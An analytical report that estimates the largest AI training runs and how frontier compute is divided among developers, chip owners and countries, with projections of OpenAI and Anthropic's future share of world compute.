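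Greenblatt inferred the number from Anthropic's overall supply of compute, roughly as follows. Suppose Anthropic had one to two gigawatts of chips in late 2025 and set aside 300 megawatts for the run. That is enough power for about 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, with a combined top speed of about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s using 8-bit numbers. Three months at 40% utilisation gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Using 16-bit numbers, H100s would deliver half that. The calculation shows that Anthropic could have done such a run, but not that it did, because the share of chips and the length of the run are both assumptions.

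Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the sources of the model's training data and mentions "substantial post-training", but gives no compute figure. The company had been a little more open about some earlier models. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reports that after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, Anthropic said the model was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger.

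In December 2026, Anthropic published its own curve for pre-training loss, a measure equivalent to perplexity, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the article also states that Anthropic's frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases "considerably less". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

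That number is surprisingly low, a fifth of Grok 4's. But Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that McCandlish was describing only "most of the Claude models we released this year", so Mythos and Fable may have used more. Nesov's own working figure for Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a third of Greenblatt's guess for Mythos.

The statement weakens guesses based on what a company could afford. Nesov had estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models, and now thinks several of them used less than 10^26. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the first Opus 4 may be too high for the same reason, although its range goes down to 5 × 10^25. The public evidence for Mythos is compatible with anything from about 10^26 to somewhat above 10^27 FLOP.

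### The largest Chinese runs

The largest Chinese training run with a compute estimate is Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but that estimate relies on benchmark scores. The estimate for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, is more reliable. Grok 4 used about 14 times as much compute as GLM-4-Plus and 20 times as much as Doubao-pro.

There are two ways to turn such a gap into years. One is to ask how long the record takes to grow by that much. At fivefold growth per year, a 14-fold gap is 1.6 years and a 20-fold gap is 1.9 years. The other is to ask when an American developer first reached the same level:

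| Chinese model | FLOP | First US model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus (Aug 2024) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Dec 2023) | 8 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 21 months |
| Pangu Ultra (Apr 2025) | 1.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 25 months |

By this measure, the best-resourced Chinese developers were less than a year behind in 2024. Grok 3 then widened the gap, but much of the gap is specific to xAI. GLM-4-Plus was behind Claude Opus 4 by a factor of only four, or less than a year of growth.

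These comparisons could also leave out a large Chinese run that didn't score well. Epoch reviewed ByteDance's releases exhaustively, but found most other Chinese models through leaderboards. A gap in compute also doesn't translate directly into a gap in ability, as DeepSeek-V2's unexpectedly high benchmark scores showed.

### Why the record has stayed flat

At four- to fivefold growth per year from GPT-3, the largest training run would have used between 4 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2025, and Grok 4 was within that range. By September 2026, the largest run would have used 2.0 × 10^27 to 8.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 4 to 16 times the compute used for Grok 4. Either the largest runs grew more slowly after mid-2025, or there were larger runs for which outsiders have no figures.

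There is good evidence that growth in training compute slowed for the models most people use. In September 2025 Epoch AI observed that most of the best-performing models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The models with the most compute, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, were often not the best. Grok 4 was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, so rivals had little reason to copy xAI. Anthropic's statement, which is a developer's own account rather than an outside estimate, extends the pattern into 2026.

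Deliberate restraint may have played a part recently. Nesov mentions that Anthropic has delayed a pre-training run until January 2027 as one of its voluntary steps to slow AI development, and guesses that the run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Compute budgets have grown so much that it would be surprising if no company had used more training compute than Grok 4 by late 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A run as expensive as Grok 4 would have cost more than Anthropic's entire compute budget in 2023, but only about 5% of what it spent in that quarter. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold per year.

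A run larger than Grok 4 could easily be missing from the record. The eight models for which Epoch's mid-2025 list gives no figure all came from OpenAI or Google. Another eight have figures that Epoch took from the developer or calculated from parameters and tokens, and none of those models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI. The fallback of estimating compute from benchmark scores stopped working at about the same time, because it does not apply to reasoning models. Epoch still describes Grok 4 as the largest known run, but this isn't strong evidence that no larger one exists, because the summary containing the statement seems partly out of date. It gives a count of about 3,200 models for a database that had more than 3,700 by late 2026.

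Companies have begun to disclose other information, but none of it can replace a FLOP figure for a particular model. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish their loss curves, though loss depends on algorithms and data as well as compute and, as Kaplan points out, does not capture reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute among different uses.

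The slowdown is therefore well supported for typical frontier models but much less so for the largest run, which alone determines the record. Anthropic's statement leaves out the models most likely to have set a new record. Both explanations could also be right. If Mythos used 10^27 FLOP, the record doubled in the nine months after Grok 4 without appearing in Epoch's summary, but it still grew at only about 2.5-fold per year, half the earlier rate.

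## How concentrated frontier compute is

xAI has carried out the largest known training run, yet at the end of 2025 it had the least computing capacity of the five leading American developers. Since May 2026 it has also rented out one of its two main data centres to a rival. How concentrated frontier compute looks therefore depends on what one counts: training runs, the chips that developers use, or the chips that companies own. A few companies lead on each measure, but they are not always the same few.

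### Training runs

The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list come from 12 developers:

| Developer | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 |
| Google | 6 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1 (speculative) |
| Meta | 2 | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | 1 |
| Seven others | 10 | 0 |

Among the others, Zhipu, Mistral and Inflection have two models each, while ByteDance, Huawei, NVIDIA and the Saudi oil company Aramco have one each.

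Training compute is more concentrated than these model counts. The 25 models with a compute estimate total about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and Grok 3 accounts for 37% of that. The seven smaller developers built ten of the 25 models but used 13% of the compute. Adding the eight OpenAI and Google models without estimates would lower both percentages.

Only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26 FLOP on the list. Including Grok 4 and the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, three or four known models had exceeded that level by July 2025. They came from xAI, OpenAI and probably Anthropic.

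The number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP should rise quickly. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 were 10 and 80. Epoch first extrapolated the size of the largest run from trends in spending, chip performance and training time. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that run as it has been since 2010.

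In the same projection, the number of models near the top grows much more slowly, and only 11 of those released in 2030 would have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The figure of 30 may prove too high, because it is based on training compute continuing to grow 4.6-fold a year, and Anthropic has since said that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP.

This complicates laws that set a fixed compute threshold. By mid-2025, the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, meant to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", already covered Aramco's model as well as OpenAI's. Regulators will need to either raise such thresholds or have enough staff to deal with hundreds of models.

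A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP when Grok 4 came out. Six models on the list reach that level, all from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. But a threshold that rises with the largest run would come to exempt models as capable as those it once covered, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so after three years a developer could match an older model with between a sixth and a 150th of the compute. A moving threshold therefore suits a law aimed at the few largest developers, while a fixed one is better for regulating models at a given level of ability.

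### Compute that developers use

In September 2026 Epoch began publishing estimates of all the chips that five developers had available for research, training and serving users, whether they owned or rented them. The unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e): a chip's top speed with 8-bit numbers, divided by that of an H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

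| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the evidence behind these figures varies a lot. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch used NVIDIA's sales to convert that power into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives almost the same figure, 1.64 million. The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts.

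For Google and Meta, the difficulty is working out how much of the parent company's compute goes to its AI lab. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 3.42 million were up and running. About half of that served Google Cloud, which includes business customers' use of Gemini. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's work took up 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the rest:

3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million

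The two DeepMind percentages involve a lot of guesswork, so OpenAI's lead is far from certain. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is nearly a 40% chance that DeepMind had more compute.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Josh You, gives three possible totals for world compute. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, which would put the five developers' share at 31%, but new chips take time to install. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million were running and the share is 38%. If it is two quarters, about 12 million were running and the share is 51%.

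The middle figure is the best of the three. The developer estimates include only working chips, so the world total should too, which rules out the 20 million figure. Even if the delay was two quarters, the share would be about 47% rather than 51%, because a longer delay would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta.

Adding the medians only approximates the median of the combined total. The difference here is probably about 2%, much less than the uncertainty in the estimates themselves. If the errors in the estimates are independent, the combined total has a 90% interval of about 5.1 to 7.4 million H100e, or 32% to 46% of 16 million.

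Five developers probably used between a third and a half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to other developers, open models, and systems such as those that choose advertisements and posts on Facebook and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) doesn't yet cover Chinese labs.

Measured against all chips sold, the five developers' share of compute rose from about 22% to 31% in 2025. Epoch AI's rougher estimates for the end of 2024 add up to about 1.5 million H100e for the five. Their compute therefore grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of chips tripled.

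### How little goes into final runs

xAI comes last in this table and first in the ranking of training runs. This is possible because developers spend most of their research compute on other things. They run experiments at various sizes, generate artificial training data, test ideas before committing to a large run, and train models that they never release.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI in 2024 with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

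| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares have wide error bars. MiniMax's depends heavily on the cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without the Hailuo models. The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than carefully planned final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Still, final runs would have to be several times more efficient than experiments to make up most of OpenAI's total FLOP.

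A company that is catching up might spend relatively more on final runs, because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question. If the pattern is real, estimating a follower's research budget from its largest run would overstate it.

Developers also need chips to serve their users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If final runs still took a tenth of research compute, they used about 5% of OpenAI's total.

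Even a record training run like Grok 4's is small compared with what a developer's whole fleet of chips can do. The run took 246 million H100-hours. In theory, all the chips xAI had in December 2025 could have done that work in 17 days, and OpenAI's could have done it in six. The size of a developer's largest run is therefore a better indicator of how it chose to use its chips than of how many it had.

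### Who owns the chips

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a newsletter, Epoch AI put their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The exact share is a little uncertain, but it rose by seven or eight percentage points in both estimates.

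Google alone owned about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of its capacity came from its own TPUs, while the other four relied mainly on NVIDIA chips.

Governments and universities used to own many of the most powerful computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that Britain, Germany and Japan, which were strong in traditional supercomputing, now play only marginal roles in AI supercomputing. It links the change to the dominance of large American companies. According to the paper, a machine's location doesn't show who uses it, because many owners rent out their systems over the internet.

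OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Epoch AI lists the owners and users of large data centres, and there is little overlap between the two among the four below. The power figures cover the computing equipment but not the cooling. They come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and, for Colossus 1, from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

| Data centre | Chip owner | Users | Power |
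|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | xAI | xAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | xAI | Anthropic | 340 MW |

Colossus 1 is the clearest case of one company owning compute that another uses. xAI built it to train its own models and still owns its 276,000 H100e, but in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, along with part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. The chips are still counted under xAI's parent, SpaceX, in ownership data, although Anthropic now decides what to run on them. Even Google, the largest owner, arranged to rent about 280,000 H100e from SpaceX starting in October 2026, while renting out its own chips to Anthropic and others.

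The hyperscalers' 71% and the five developers' 38% overlap, so adding them would count some chips twice. The chips at New Carlisle, for example, count towards both Amazon's share of ownership and Anthropic's share of use. Google and Meta belong to both groups, although their AI labs get only about half the compute their parent companies have running.

Renting compute has let two companies that own almost no chips reach the top of the industry. It also leaves them dependent on suppliers that may compete with them, as Google does with Anthropic. Both reportedly want to invest in their own compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

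### The gap between the United States and China

The five hyperscalers are all American, so American companies own at least 71% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5%, a share that has fallen over time. Their compute amounts to a little over a million H100 equivalents, about as much as Anthropic alone was using.

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. One estimate puts smuggling at more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips in 2024. Even if they were all H100s, 100,000 chips would add only about a tenth to the Chinese total. Rented compute is harder to measure and could matter more for what Chinese developers can use.

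The gap between individual sites is similar. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e in November 2026. That is 7% of the 1.11 million H100e that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives for xAI's site in August. A larger Chinese site, Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei, has about 130,000 H100e, or 12% of Colossus 2.

Power is a poor guide to computing capacity in these comparisons, because Horinger gets only about 40% as much computing speed per megawatt as Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*, citing Bloomberg, reported in August 2026 that Z.ai had switched on part of a one-gigawatt site. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt of computing equipment would provide nearly 500,000 H100e. That would make it by far the largest of these Chinese sites, but with less than half the computing capacity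 of Colossus 2.

Chip production will probably keep the gap wide. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's supply of it to be 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, NVIDIA's advantage in computing speed per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these ratios imply that NVIDIA's total output of computing power would be about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

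### Could OpenAI and Anthropic take most of the world's compute?

Josh You argues that the headroom left by the top developers could disappear within a few years. In his illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of world compute, close to the 18% implied by the December 2025 medians. Their compute then grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

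The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. It would exceed 100% in the sixth year, so the growth rates can't all last that long.

The result depends heavily on the difference between two large and uncertain growth rates:

| Growth of the two developers | Growth of the world | Time to 40% | Time to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
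| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.8 years | 9.7 years |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | never | never |

Data from late 2026 suggest that compute is becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while world compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. If the two developers' compute grew as fast as their spending, they would have about 10 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, or 24% of the world total of about 42 million, up from 18%.

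But spending may overstate the growth in compute, because rental prices have risen. Google's deal with SpaceX works out at about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than twice what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was paying in 2024. Josh You estimated that prices had generally risen about 30% by May 2026. If the two developers had paid 30% more for all their compute, their share would hardly have grown. It probably grew more than that, since they rent much of their compute on long contracts and newer chips offer more computing power for the money. Forecasts that each would have five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026 also suggest faster growth.

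World supply could also grow faster. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. But that is only one quarter, and Epoch AI finds that growth in the capacity added each quarter has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Money may be a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. But OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter. Compute therefore already takes up most of their revenue, and spending can't outgrow revenue for long without outside money.

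So far, AI developers have found the money for compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres, much of it arranged before the company's revenue jumped. The hyperscalers' finances are stretched as well. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed their combined capital spending on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

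The larger the two developers' share becomes, the more their growth depends on total chip production. Josh You calculates that once they can no longer increase their share, growing fourfold a year would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

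They also have to compete with other buyers for the chips. Cloud companies have already committed much of their capacity under long contracts, and Google and Meta have their own labs to supply. If revenue keeps growing, a share of a quarter to a third looks likely within a year or two. A share of 80% would require Google, the largest owner of AI compute, to rent most of its chips to DeepMind's rivals.
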